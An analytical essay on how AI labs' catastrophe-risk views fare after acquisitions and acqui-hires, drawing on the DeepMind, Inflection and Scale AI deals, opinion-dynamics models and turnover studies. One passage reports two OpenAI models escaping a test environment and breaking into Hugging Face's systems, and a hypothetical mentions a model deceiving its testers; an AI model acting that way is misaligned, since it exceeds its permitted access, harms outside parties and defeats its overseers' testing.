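# Whose view of AI catastrophe risk prevails after an acquisition or acqui-hire

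## The deals, and what it means for a risk view to prevail

AI companies often grow by absorbing other AI companies. Some buy a smaller lab outright, while others hire most of its staff but leave the company in existence. Either way, people who used to work under separate managements now share one, and they may disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Some people in the field believe advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Catastrophe risk is the chance of harm on that scale. Others in the field think the danger is remote or imaginary. *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (Kahn, 2023) reported that Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, thought people who worried that AI might end humanity were being "preposterous". Two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's main AI laboratory, had signed a public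 warning about that risk.

A risk view is a person's or group's judgement of how likely an AI catastrophe is and what people should do about it. When a deal joins two groups with different risk views, the company still has to make a single decision on each question, such as whether to release a model or sign a contract. Somebody's judgement governs those decisions, and readers can't tell whose from ownership alone.

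Four deals illustrate the question: Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, Google's merger of DeepMind with its own Brain group in 2023, Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team in 2024, and Meta's arrangement with Scale AI in 2025. Each took a different form, and the form determines who works for whom afterwards.

### Who becomes whose employee

In a full acquisition, the buyer owns the company and employs its staff, directly or through a subsidiary. Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, this way. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, cited a report by the technology site Re/code that Google was paying $400 million, largely for the people, and that its chief executive, Larry Page, had led the deal himself. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put the price above $500 million. Other reports put it as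 high as $650 million.

An owner can replace the acquired company's directors and rewrite its internal rules, so a team that wants a lasting say over safety has to bargain for it before the sale. DeepMind obtained such a negotiated safeguard from Google, a promise of an ethics board. According to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, DeepMind itself stipulated the board, and Google planned to place the team inside its search group.

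Alphabet, Google's parent company, already owned both Google Brain and DeepMind when it combined them in April 2023, so the merger involved no sale. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *Google DeepMind* that Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind, would run the combined unit. The leader of a laboratory that Google had bought nine years earlier thus took charge of researchers Google had hired itself, and after that the labels "acquirer" and "acquired team" no longer matched who gave the orders. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Alphabet's latest move to keep up with its rivals.

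Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, was an acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to obtain a company's people. Microsoft used a licence-and-hire deal, in which employees individually accept job offers from the buyer, and the buyer separately pays their old company for the right to use its technology. The most detailed public account is *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft hired almost the whole team and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring in return for a fee, and Inflection remained a separate company. Microsoft told the regulator that buying Inflection outright was not an option, since Microsoft already had a chatbot and wanted neither Pi's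 users nor another trademark.

The regulator ruled that the arrangement still counted as a merger, though one that did little harm to competition. It judged that the team's shared know-how was the core of the business, and that with this know-how and the licence, the same people could continue Inflection's product plans inside Microsoft. A group that can bring its product plans to a new employer might also bring its risk culture, meaning the risk views, habits and rules that members of an organisation share and teach to newcomers. A written safety policy that Inflection adopted, however, binds Inflection and does not move with the staff.

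Meta's deal with Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, moved even fewer people. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would invest $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, that Scale would remain independent, and that its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would leave for Meta with a small group of colleagues while keeping his seat on Scale's board. A second Fortune article (2025) called the deal "the world's most expensive acqui-hire". Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the shares carried no votes. Meta therefore gained Scale's leader and nearly half of the company's value, but not formal control or most of the staff, who kept whatever risk culture they had.

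In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella (2024) announced that Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, would report directly to him as head of Microsoft, and that Karén Simonyan, Inflection's chief scientist, would report to Suleyman. In *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’ with Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang*, McKay wrote that Meta put every AI unit into a new organisation that answers to Mark Zuckerberg, with Wang as chief AI officer.

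| Deal | Reported price | What moved | Whom the leader answered to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google buys DeepMind, 2014 | About $400 million to $650 million | The whole company | Google's management; Larry Page led the purchase |
| Google merges Brain with DeepMind, 2023 | None (internal) | Both research groups, into one unit | Hassabis headed the unit, under Sundar Pichai |
| Microsoft hires Inflection's team, 2024 | $650 million, largely for a licence | Two co-founders, most of about 70 staff, and rights to the technology | Suleyman to Satya Nadella |
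| Meta invests in Scale AI, 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Wang and a small group | Wang to Mark Zuckerberg |

The Inflection figures come from Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024), which relied on a person familiar with the transaction. The price of a deal is a poor guide to how much of a company's risk culture the buyer takes on. Meta paid about twenty-two times as much as Microsoft but hired a much smaller share of the target company's staff.

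### Five things that can come apart

A deal can leave a risk view intact in some parts of how a company works and remove it from others, so knowing what the merged company's leaders believe is not enough to tell whose view prevailed. Five things need separate attention: what people say they believe, what the company has committed to in writing, who has the authority to decide, how much money and staff safety work receives, and what the company does when safety requires it to give something up.

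Stated belief is the easiest to observe. For these companies, the most convenient record is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its signers agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers from Google DeepMind include Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, the chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, and the researchers David Silver and Ian Goodfellow. A copy of the Center's list from one day after publication includes more than thirty people from that laboratory. Two senior Google executives from outside it, James Manyika and Marian Croak, also signed. Suleyman signed as chief executive of Inflection, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed too.

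Nobody of that rank at Meta signed the extinction statement. The organisers noted this in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) identified LeCun as the only winner of the Turing Award for neural networks who had not signed. The leading signatories also include nobody from Scale AI, and neither Pichai nor Nadella, the chief executives of the two acquirers whose senior technologists signed. LeCun had publicly explained his refusal, but the chief executives' absence could reflect either disbelief in the risk or the ordinary caution of someone running a listed company.

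The timing of the deals limits what we can learn from the signatures. Microsoft hired Suleyman ten months after he, Scott and Horvitz had all endorsed the same sentence, so the deal had no disagreement over that sentence to resolve. If they later disagreed, it was about how much weight the danger deserved against other aims. At Google, the sentence came nine years after the company bought DeepMind and a month after DeepMind merged with Brain. The signatures show that executives on both sides took extinction seriously in 2023, but we would need evidence from before 2014 to tell whether Google's people had learned that from DeepMind or had thought so all along. We also can't tell from the job titles which Google DeepMind signers had come from Brain.

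The organisers also kept the sentence short so that people with different opinions could endorse it together. They checked each signature by email or personal contact, so the list is a reliable record of who signed. It doesn't show how probable each signer thought extinction was or what each would give up to prevent it, which are the parts of a risk view that matter most inside a company.

Written commitments go further, because they name an action. They include negotiated safeguards, such as an ethics board, and frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities in a developer's models to required safeguards. A conditional pledge in such a framework takes effect only when someone with the authority to do so declares that the condition has been met. In its framework, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledges to pause development if a model reaches the highest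 risk tier, "critical", until the company can build better controls. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed that threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

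That authority is a decision right, meaning the power to settle matters such as whether to release a model or sign a contract. A person's title is an unreliable guide to it. Nadella put Suleyman in charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, including the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. In the same message, he left overall AI strategy with Kevin Scott, including decisions on system architecture and partnerships, and reaffirmed that Microsoft would keep building on OpenAI's models. Suleyman could therefore formally decide a good deal about how Copilot behaved but much less about which powerful models Microsoft helped create, and the choice of models matters more to someone worried about catastrophe.

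Google divided authority too. Hassabis took charge of developing Google's most capable general AI systems. Jeff Dean became chief scientist for both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reported to Pichai, while research on responsible AI stayed in Google Research under Manyika. In a message published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis included the aim "to simplify the way we make decisions". Simpler decision-making usually means fewer people can block a decision, and whether that strengthens or weakens caution depends on who remains. Meta's published description is vaguer. The company's profile page, Meta's *Alexandr Wang*, credits him with "an integral role in shaping Meta’s AI vision", which leaves unclear whether he has a veto.

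Safety work's share of money and staff can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. If a laboratory of 100 people, ten of them safety researchers, grows to 1,000 after a deal and keeps the same ten, the safety share of staff falls from 10% to 1%. Computing power matters as much as headcount, since safety researchers need the same expensive chips as the teams that train new models. Counting safety staff only in the laboratory that builds the largest models will give too low a figure when responsible-AI research sits in a different division, as at Google after the merger.

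The last of the five is how the company acts when safety requires giving something up. An inexpensive test is weak evidence, because a company that thinks catastrophe absurd will still run one to please its customers. Delaying a launch, refusing a contract or keeping a finished model off the market is stronger evidence, since people with different risk views would have chosen differently. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is a borderline example. Nolan reported that the company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI had never intended to sell that model, so it gave up some research but no revenue.

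Of these five, conduct that involves a sacrifice carries the most weight, since preventing a catastrophe depends on what companies do. Occasions for it are rare and often secret, so for long stretches decision rights are the best available predictor of what a company will do on the next one. Budgets indicate whether anyone could carry out a cautious decision. Commitments and beliefs matter mostly through their effect on the other three.

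### Five possible outcomes

A view can prevail only where there was something to disagree about. The two groups' risk views must call for different decisions on some matter, the company must then decide in line with one of them, and it must do so because of the people who hold that view. The final condition is the hardest to establish. A company that delays a model may have listened to its new safety team, or it may have found a bug. With that understood, a deal can end in five ways:

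- The acquirer's view prevails. Where the two views conflict, decisions follow the acquirer's, whether because its managers overrule the acquired team or because they win it over.
- The acquired team's view prevails. Its judgement governs the disputed decisions, including some in parts of the acquirer that it never belonged to.
- The two views blend. The combined company settles on a rule or a judgement that neither group held before, such as releasing a model to a few vetted customers when one side wanted a general launch and the other wanted none.
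- Each view survives in its own unit. Both groups go on deciding about their own work in their own way. This requires a low degree of integration, meaning that the acquirer has left the team largely separate from its own structure.
- Outside pressure overrides both. A government, a competitor, a court or a large customer forces a decision that neither group would have made by itself.

Outside pressure can push a company towards caution or away from it. In 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own after officials assessed its capabilities. Competition mostly pushes away from caution, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals. If an acquirer makes a decision out of that fear, its view of the risk did not produce the result,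 and its executives may be as worried as the staff they acquired.

Each outcome applies to a particular issue, so a single deal may produce several. An acquirer's view might prevail on military contracts while the acquired team sets the rules for publishing research.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a large software company buys a laboratory of forty people whose director could stop any release before the deal. Two years later, the forty are as worried as ever. They sign open letters and write a memo opposing a major launch. A product vice-president reads the memo and launches on schedule. A survey would show that the team's risk view hasn't changed, but the acquirer's view has prevailed on the launch. This isn't a case of separate survival, because a view that survives in a unit has to govern something there, and this team can no longer decide what happens to its own models. The result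 would be a blend if the vice-president had chosen to delay the launch for two months to run the tests the memo proposed, because persuasion counts as influence even when the team has no veto.

In another company, the executives regard talk of extinction as science fiction, but they adopt the acquired team's policy of testing every new model for dangerous abilities before release because corporate customers like to see one. As long as the policy determines releases, the team's view prevails in what the company does, whatever the executives privately believe. But if customers stop asking for the policy, the executives will have no reason of their own to defend it. The policy also works badly in cases the team did not foresee. Suppose it lists biological and cyber weapons, and a model turns out to be good at deceiving its testers. The team, which wrote the policy out of fear of losing control,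 would extend it at once, while executives who adopted it to help sales would object that it does not cover deception. If a law had required the tests, rather than customers, the case would count as outside pressure, even though the team wrote the policy.

In the third case, a founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% sells the company, takes a senior post with the buyer, and a year later puts the chance at 2%. The acquirer now has an ally with the credibility of a former critic, without anyone having been overruled. The acquirer's view may have prevailed by converting the founder. Alternatively, new experiments may have reassured the founder, in which case the evidence settled the dispute and neither side won. Or the founder may still believe the chance is 20% and have learned which number an executive can give in public. A founder persuaded by evidence should be able to name it,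 and well-informed people outside the company should have moved in the same direction. One who is only being discreet will say 20% to old friends and may still argue for delay in private meetings.

### Evidence from before and after

Identifying any of the three cases requires records from before the deal as well as after it. Without a baseline, nobody could tell whether a merged company is full of worried researchers because of the acquired team's influence. The most useful baseline is a set of dated statements that each side made before negotiations began, since people who hope to close a sale have reason to sound agreeable. It also includes the policies then in force at each company, the names of those who could stop a release, and any occasion on which either company had given up money for safety.

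After a deal, it matters to track individuals as well as averages, because turnover and persuasion can change an average by the same amount. Suppose 60 of a laboratory's 100 staff consider catastrophe a serious danger. In the two years after the sale, 20 of the 60 resign, and the acquirer replaces them with people who are not concerned. The number of worried staff falls to 40, though nobody has changed their mind. The number would also fall to 40 if everyone stayed and 20 of the worried staff were persuaded that the danger was not serious. Only a record of who held which view, and when, can distinguish the two cases.

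The same difficulty arises in the public record. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day it appeared and counted 1,134, including 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was among them. Hiring accounts for part of the apparent change of mind at Meta, whose leaders did not sign the 2023 statement. When signatories move between companies, the count at each company changes even if nobody's beliefs do. Dawn Song signed in 2023 as a professor at Berkeley and in 2026 as a vice-president for AI research at Meta. Anca Dragan also signed first from Berkeley, and then as head of AI safety and alignment at Google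 DeepMind. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein signed first as a scientist at Google DeepMind and then as an employee of Anthropic.

The signers of the two statements also asked for different things, so the totals do not form a series. A person can want tools for a slowdown without expecting extinction. The Decoder found that the signers' published comments showed they disagreed with each other about the text they had signed.

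Comparing an acquired company with similar companies that did no deal helps separate the deal's effect from outside pressure. If the share of staff working on safety falls from 10% to 6% at an acquired laboratory and from 10% to 7% at a similar independent one, most of the decline probably has an industry-wide cause, and the deal accounts for about one percentage point of the four. The estimate's accuracy depends on how similar the two laboratories are, and a close match is hard to find because there are so few large AI developers.

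The best evidence would be records of specific disputes, including a memo that opposed a launch, who ruled on it, the reason they gave, and what the company then did. With these records, an observer could tell whether a team lost an argument or was never consulted, and whether a policy held under pressure or was never tested. Companies seldom publish them. Information about these disputes tends to come from lawsuits, regulators' inquiries, leaks and former employees' recollections, and people who left after losing an argument have more reason to describe it than those who won and stayed.

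## How beliefs change when one group joins another

Companies rarely publish their arguments about safety, so most of what researchers know about merged groups comes from mathematical models and studies of firms outside AI. Separate models cover persuasion, turnover and changes in who decides, and an acquired team's view of risk survives under different conditions in each.

### Persuasion as repeated averaging

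In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a model in which people form opinions by averaging. Each person gives a fixed weight to everyone's opinion, including their own, and the weights add up to 1. In every round, each person replaces their old opinion with the weighted average of what everybody thought in the round before. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, writes the rule as

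xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of person i in round t, a number between 0 and 1, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j.

Wolitzky works through a case with three people. Person 1 gives all three opinions, including their own, the same weight. Person 2 gives half the weight to person 1's opinion and half to their own, while person 3 gives a quarter to person 2's and three-quarters to their own. Person 1 starts with an opinion of 1 and the others start with 0. After one round their opinions are 1/3, 1/2 and 0. After two rounds they are 5/18, 5/12 and 1/8, and in the long run all three converge to 3/11.

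The final number is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the weights in it measure each person's long-run influence, s. They satisfy

sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢ Aᵢⱼ

so a person's influence is the total attention they get, with attention from influential people counting for more. In the example, person 1 has 3/11 of the influence and the other two have 4/11 each. Persons 1 and 3 each have one listener besides themselves, and person 1's listener is the more attentive of the two. Person 3 still ends up with more influence, because person 3 hardly listens to anyone else.

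For a deal between two companies, it is simplest to treat the acquirer's researchers as one person and the acquired team as another. If the acquirer's side gives a weight of a to the team's opinion, and the team gives a weight of b to the acquirer's, the influence equation leads to

final opinion = (b × acquirer's starting opinion + a × team's starting opinion) ÷ (a + b)

Suppose the acquirer's researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the team puts it at 10%. If the researchers give the team's estimate a weight of 5% and the team gives theirs a weight of 20%, each round of updating closes a quarter of the remaining gap, and everyone ends up at 3.6%. If both sides gave each other equal weight, they would settle at 6%. If the researchers ignored the team, the team would drift to 2%. The result depends on these weights rather than on headcount, so in this model the final estimate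 can end up closer to a small team's if the larger group listens to the team more than the team listens to it. Size matters only because people in a large group mostly hear from each other.

Agreement isn't guaranteed. Abramson's *Some Selected Consensus Approaches* shows that a group will reach agreement if, after some number of rounds, at least one person's opinion has reached everybody else, directly or through colleagues. Two groups that never listen to each other keep their own opinions, so after an acquisition each view would survive in its own unit.

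The least realistic assumption in DeGroot's model is that the weights people give each other's opinions stay fixed. Herbert Moskowitz and Steve Bajgier tested this assumption in 1978, in an experiment that Abramson summarises. Participants estimated quantities such as the share of Purdue University students on academic probation, and revised their estimates over several rounds, either in panel discussions or through the Delphi method, in which a group exchanges answers without meeting. The model predicted the results poorly with constant weights. The weights shifted between rounds, and people who expressed a narrower range of uncertainty tended to get more weight. Formulas that gave more weight to people with narrower ranges predicted the results considerably better.

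If the same thing happens in arguments about AI, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 40% will have less influence than a colleague who is sure it is below 2%, even if the evidence justifies the wider range. The experiment can't establish that it does, because its questions had answers that could be looked up, and a confident participant may well have known more than the others. Confidence is a worse sign of knowledge about the probability of an AI catastrophe, which nobody can look up.

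People may also listen to each other less over time. Abramson describes an extension by Chatterjee and Seneta (1977) in which the weights can change from round to round, and the group can still reach agreement if positions harden slowly enough. For two groups, if the combined weight that they give each other (a + b) falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the gap eventually closes. If it falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, half of the gap never closes, so an 8-point disagreement would settle at 4 points.

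Wolitzky also describes a variant in which people average only opinions close to their own. With a cut-off of five percentage points, researchers who put the risk at 2% and those who put it at 10% would never influence each other directly, but a few colleagues at 6% could bring them together. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison simulated a similar process in organisations. Every member influences every other member, and the strength of each tie changes with how culturally similar the two people are. Scattering a team across the acquirer's departments, rather than keeping it in its own building, breaks up the ties through which team members reinforce each other's view.

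Agreement is also little evidence of who was right. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) studies when people who average opinions in DeGroot's way end up close to the truth. It assumes that everyone starts with an independent estimate containing some random error. In a large group the errors cancel, but only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If everyone listens only to one person, they all adopt that person's starting opinion, including its errors. People in the model also don't account for repetition, so someone who hears one executive's opinion from five colleagues treats it as five separate opinions. Staff at an acquired laboratory may therefore come to share the chief executive's view of the risk without learning anything about the risk. The assumption of independent estimates is also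 doubtful, since AI researchers read the same papers and often trained under the same people.

### Hiring, socialisation and departure

Real laboratories lose and replace staff every year, whereas in DeGroot's model the same people talk to each other indefinitely. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll built a formal model of organisational culture based on hiring, turnover and socialisation, the process by which members teach newcomers how people there think and behave. They ran the model as a computer simulation and applied it to growing and shrinking organisations, top management teams, terrorist groups, and the integration of cultures after a merger.

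The basic accounting fits in one line. This equation is a simplification and not one of Harrison and Carroll's own:

new average = (1 − q) × [m + s × (h − m)] + q × r

The team's average opinion starts at m. Over a year, a share q of the team leaves, and recruits with an average opinion of r replace them. Those who stay move a fraction s of the way towards h, the view the rest of the company holds and teaches.

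Suppose an acquired team puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, while everyone else in the company puts it at 2%. Within a year, 34% of the team leaves, and their replacements also say 2%. If those who stay don't change their minds, the team's average falls to 7.3%. If they move a tenth of the way towards the company's view, it falls to 6.8%. In this example, turnover lowers the average much more than persuasion does.

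The equation also shows why control over hiring matters. If the team chooses its own recruits and picks people who say 10%, then r equals m, and turnover doesn't change the team's view however many people leave. An acquirer that takes over recruitment can replace that view within a few years through turnover, without persuading anyone. Safety-minded leaders who want their laboratory's risk culture to outlast a sale may therefore gain more from the right to hire than from bonuses that retain current staff.

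Departures probably aren't random, although the simple version treats them that way. If the people furthest from the company's view are the most likely to resign, the average falls faster than one would expect from the resignation rate alone.

### Disagreement and delegation

A team can keep its staff and its opinions and still lose every decision. *Culture Clash*, a 2010 paper by the economist Eric Van den Steen, explains why a merger makes this more likely. Van den Steen treats corporate culture as shared beliefs and values, and concludes that shared beliefs lead managers to delegate more and monitor less. Employees are more satisfied, work harder, coordinate faster, communicate more, and spend less effort lobbying their superiors. The drawbacks are that people experiment less and collect less information.

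Some arithmetic, again simpler than the paper's, shows the logic of delegation. A manager has to settle a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether each new model is safe to release, and is 90% sure of being right about each. An employee who would decide these questions in the manager's place agrees with the manager on nine out of ten. From the manager's point of view, the employee will get 82% of the answers right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so delegation costs only eight percentage points of accuracy. If the two agree on just half the questions, the manager expects the employee to be right 50% of the time, and the cost of delegation rises to 40 points. In general,

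expected loss from delegating = (1 − p) × (2v − 1)

where p is the share of questions on which they agree and v is the manager's confidence. A manager takes back the decision when this loss is larger than the cost of dealing with the matter personally. The employee's actual accuracy does not enter the formula. An employee who is right every time still looks unreliable to a confident manager who disagrees.

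When two companies merge, each with its own shared beliefs, managers oversee people who disagree with them more often than their old staff did. Managers then delegate less and check more, and employees spend more time lobbying, which is the reverse of what happens when beliefs are shared. The view of whoever has authority prevails, and headcount and eloquence make little difference unless they change who that is. On this account, a leader from the acquired team who gets that authority will centralise decisions just as readily as one from the acquirer.

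The merged company will probably also run more tests. Testing looks like a waste of time when everyone agrees that a model is safe, but two groups that disagree each have a reason to run a test, because each expects it to prove them right. An acquired team that keeps disagreeing could therefore cause its new employer to test models more thoroughly, even if the team's view never prevails on a launch.

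### An invented laboratory of 270 people

A hypothetical example shows how much the models differ. An acquirer has 200 AI researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. It buys a company whose 70 researchers put it at 10%. In the first year, 12% of the original group and 34% of the newcomers leave, about 24 people from each.

| Situation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the deal, every opinion counts equally | (200 × 2% + 70 × 10%) ÷ 270 | 4.1% |
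| A year later, all 48 replacements say 2% | (224 × 2% + 46 × 10%) ÷ 270 | 3.4% |
| A year later, but the acquired team hired 24 replacements who say 10% | (200 × 2% + 70 × 10%) ÷ 270 | 4.1% |
| A year later, all replacements say 2%, and a leader who says 10% has half the weight | ½ × 10% + ½ × 3.4% | 6.7% |
| An executive outside the group, who says 1%, decides alone | None | 1% |

Averaging is a defensible way to summarise the group. Abramson proved that, when all members count equally, it is the only rule under which the group's probabilities add up to 1, its figure for an event depends only on the members' figures for that event, and the group adopts any figure that all members give. But companies seldom decide anything by averaging probabilities. If the 270 researchers voted to choose between 2% and 10%, 2% would win by 200 votes to 70 on the day of the deal and by 224 to 46 a year later.

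The average risk estimate falls from 4.1% to 3.4% although nobody has changed their mind. All of the fall comes from the 24 departures from the acquired team. The acquirer also loses 24 of its own researchers, but their replacements hold the same views, so losing twice as many would not affect the result.

The leader's effect depends on whether the leader also listens to the staff. After one round of giving the leader's opinion half the weight, the staff would say 6.7%. If they kept doing this and the leader never budged, their average would rise to 8.3% after a second round, 9.2% after a third, and eventually 10%. It would stay at 6.7% only if the leader gave the staff's opinion as much weight as they gave the leader's. One stubborn leader can therefore outweigh a majority of more than four to one if the majority keeps taking the leader's opinion into account.

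Suppose the company delays any model whose estimated chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds 5%. Under a simple average, it would release the model both on the day of the deal and a year later. With the influential leader, it would delay. With the outside executive, it would release the model even if all 270 researchers estimated 10%, unless the executive chose to take their opinion into account. In this example, changing who decides affects the release more than a year of resignations does.

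### Who leaves after the sale of a start-up

The example assumes that an observer can see what everyone believes. Studies of real mergers don't show this, because researchers wanted to explain other things, such as why acquired staff resign or why merged firms perform badly, and needed outcomes they could count soon after a deal. A payroll record shows who employs someone and what they earn, but not what they think. Researchers also can't score forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Most of the data comes from years when hardly any company had a view on whether AI might cause human extinction. We can therefore use the research to estimate the departure rate in the example, but not the probabilities.

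The departure rates come from J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus* (2019). Kim used US Census records that link employees to employers, and identified 3,700 purchases of high-tech start-ups under ten years old between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared about 230,000 of the start-ups' workers with 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year, matching individuals by earnings, age and gender. In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the matched hires. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, gave the first figure as 33%, but also reported that buyers kept 66% of acquired workers, which implies 34%. The invented laboratory's average is 3.4% with either figure.

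The 12% is probably too high for the 200 established researchers in the example, because the comparison group consists of new hires, who tend to leave more often than long-serving employees. This doesn't affect the result, since the researchers' replacements hold the same view as they did. The 34% does affect the result, and it may be too low. Kim counted only people who had worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, which excluded roughly a tenth of the acquired workers, who never really joined. An estimate of how much of a start-up's risk culture the acquirer will get should count those people as lost too.

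Kim also left out founders and the earliest employees because they might have had a say in the sale. The results were similar with them included. For a study of risk views, though, founders matter most, because they usually set the risk culture and negotiate any safeguards. An average over the whole workforce is weak evidence of whether a particular founder will stay.

The records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. If the buyer had fired many of the acquired workers, those who left should have been more likely to become unemployed than other leavers, but Kim found no major difference. The gap in departure rates between acquired workers and ordinary hires narrowed over the following two years, because most of the acquired workers who were going to leave had done so quickly and the ordinary hires partly caught up. Across Kim's estimates, the gap ranged from 22 percentage points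 down to 8.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their employer, while most acquired workers learn of the sale after others have agreed to it, and some then find that they don't like the new company. Kim describes Yahoo's 2005 purchase of the internet-calling company Dialpad, after which more than 70% of Dialpad's roughly 40 employees left within three years. They complained that Yahoo cared more about procedures than about speed. A founder also complained to Kim about "the slowness of a big company." A researcher who feared an AI catastrophe might have nearly the opposite concern, and so might welcome the extra procedures and stay.

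To test the explanation, Kim gave each company a higher score if more of its former employees had moved to young firms before the deal. Acquired workers from the quarter of start-ups with the highest scores were about 12 percentage points more likely to leave within three years than those from the lowest quarter. The same score did not predict departures among ordinary hires. A later draft, *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020), reported that acquired workers were roughly 50% more likely to leave in the first year if their start-up had scored higher than the buyer. Researchers could adapt the method to risk views by counting how many of an AI laboratory's former staff had moved to safety organisations before its sale. A high count would suggest that the remaining staff are also concerned about safety and might leave if the buyer does not share that concern.

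Among acquired workers, high earners were more likely to leave than their lower-paid colleagues, starting about two years after the deal, whereas high earners among ordinary hires were less likely to leave. Kim suspects the acquired workers waited until they owned a large part of the shares the buyer had promised them. If pay reflects seniority, the most influential colleagues leave late, after an early wave of more junior departures. A survey taken one year after a sale would then overstate how much of the team's influence survives.

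Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, combined data on two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies with more than 30 million résumés, and also found that acquired employees left at a much higher rate than matched hires. Kim cites a smaller study with a different result, in which Chatterji and Patro (2014) collected roughly 100 acqui-hires from 2009 to 2013 and found that about 90% of the engineers stayed for at least a year. An acquirer that does a deal to get the people has more reason to keep them. If 10% of the acquired team left, the average in the invented laboratory would fall only to 3.9%. The 10% rate may be a better guide to Microsoft's deal with Inflection than the rate for start-ups whose staff had no choice, because each Inflection employee could accept or refuse a job offer.

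People who leave take their risk view with them. Kim (2020) studied the same Census data further in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* and found that acquisitions lead more of the acquired staff to found new companies. Kim reasons that a new owner may not prioritize their ideas, so they pursue them elsewhere. Mustafa Suleyman, for example, co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought, and later co-founded Inflection. A view that does not prevail inside an acquirer can therefore become the founding view of a competitor, although the competitor may face the same commercial pressures as the acquirer.

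### Integration and autonomy

The acquirer can influence how many people leave. In the published version of the research, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim found that the turnover gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires was smaller when the founders stayed, when the workers had been at the start-up longer, and when the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. Each of these conditions preserves working relationships within the team, which probably help preserve its risk view. However, buyers may also choose to keep separate the start-ups whose staff were happiest to begin with, which could explain some of the lower turnover.

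According to *Acqui-hires*, a study of how buyers redeploy the people they obtain, teams with disruptive know-how tend to stay together inside one of the buyer's existing business units, and their founders get high-status positions. Buyers disperse teams with more conventional know-how. Founders are more likely to leave early when the buyer's treatment doesn't suit the type of know-how. A team whose technology the buyer considers disruptive therefore has a better chance of keeping its people, its leader and, with them, its risk culture. The buyer keeps such a team together for its technology, so it would do the same for a team that thought AI catastrophe risk was absurd.

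Keeping a team separate makes it harder to work with. In a laboratory experiment for *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer had participants in small "firms" identify office pictures from each other's descriptions. With practice, each firm developed its own shorthand for the pictures. When the experimenters merged pairs of firms, performance fell. Participants had expected the merged firms to do better than they did, and they tended to blame the people from the other firm instead of the conflicting shorthands.

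The experiment concerns conventions, and one shorthand for a picture is as good as another, whereas a group's view of catastrophe risk can be wrong. But laboratories develop shorthand too. If one group uses "safe" to mean that a model passed its tests and the other uses it to mean that no plausible test would reveal a danger, they can approve the same sentence and later disagree about what they approved. If each group then blames the dispute on the other's character, it will probably listen less, and in DeGroot's model groups that listen to each other less take longer to agree.

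Large companies that buy small technology firms face a trade-off. They want to use what the firm has already invented, which requires coordination and therefore integration, but they also want its future inventions, which come more easily to a team that runs its own affairs. In *Organizing for Innovation* (2006), Phanish Puranam, Harbir Singh and Maurizio Zollo found that integration made an acquired firm less likely to launch new products immediately after the deal, especially if it had not launched a product before. This harm disappeared as the firms' technology matured.

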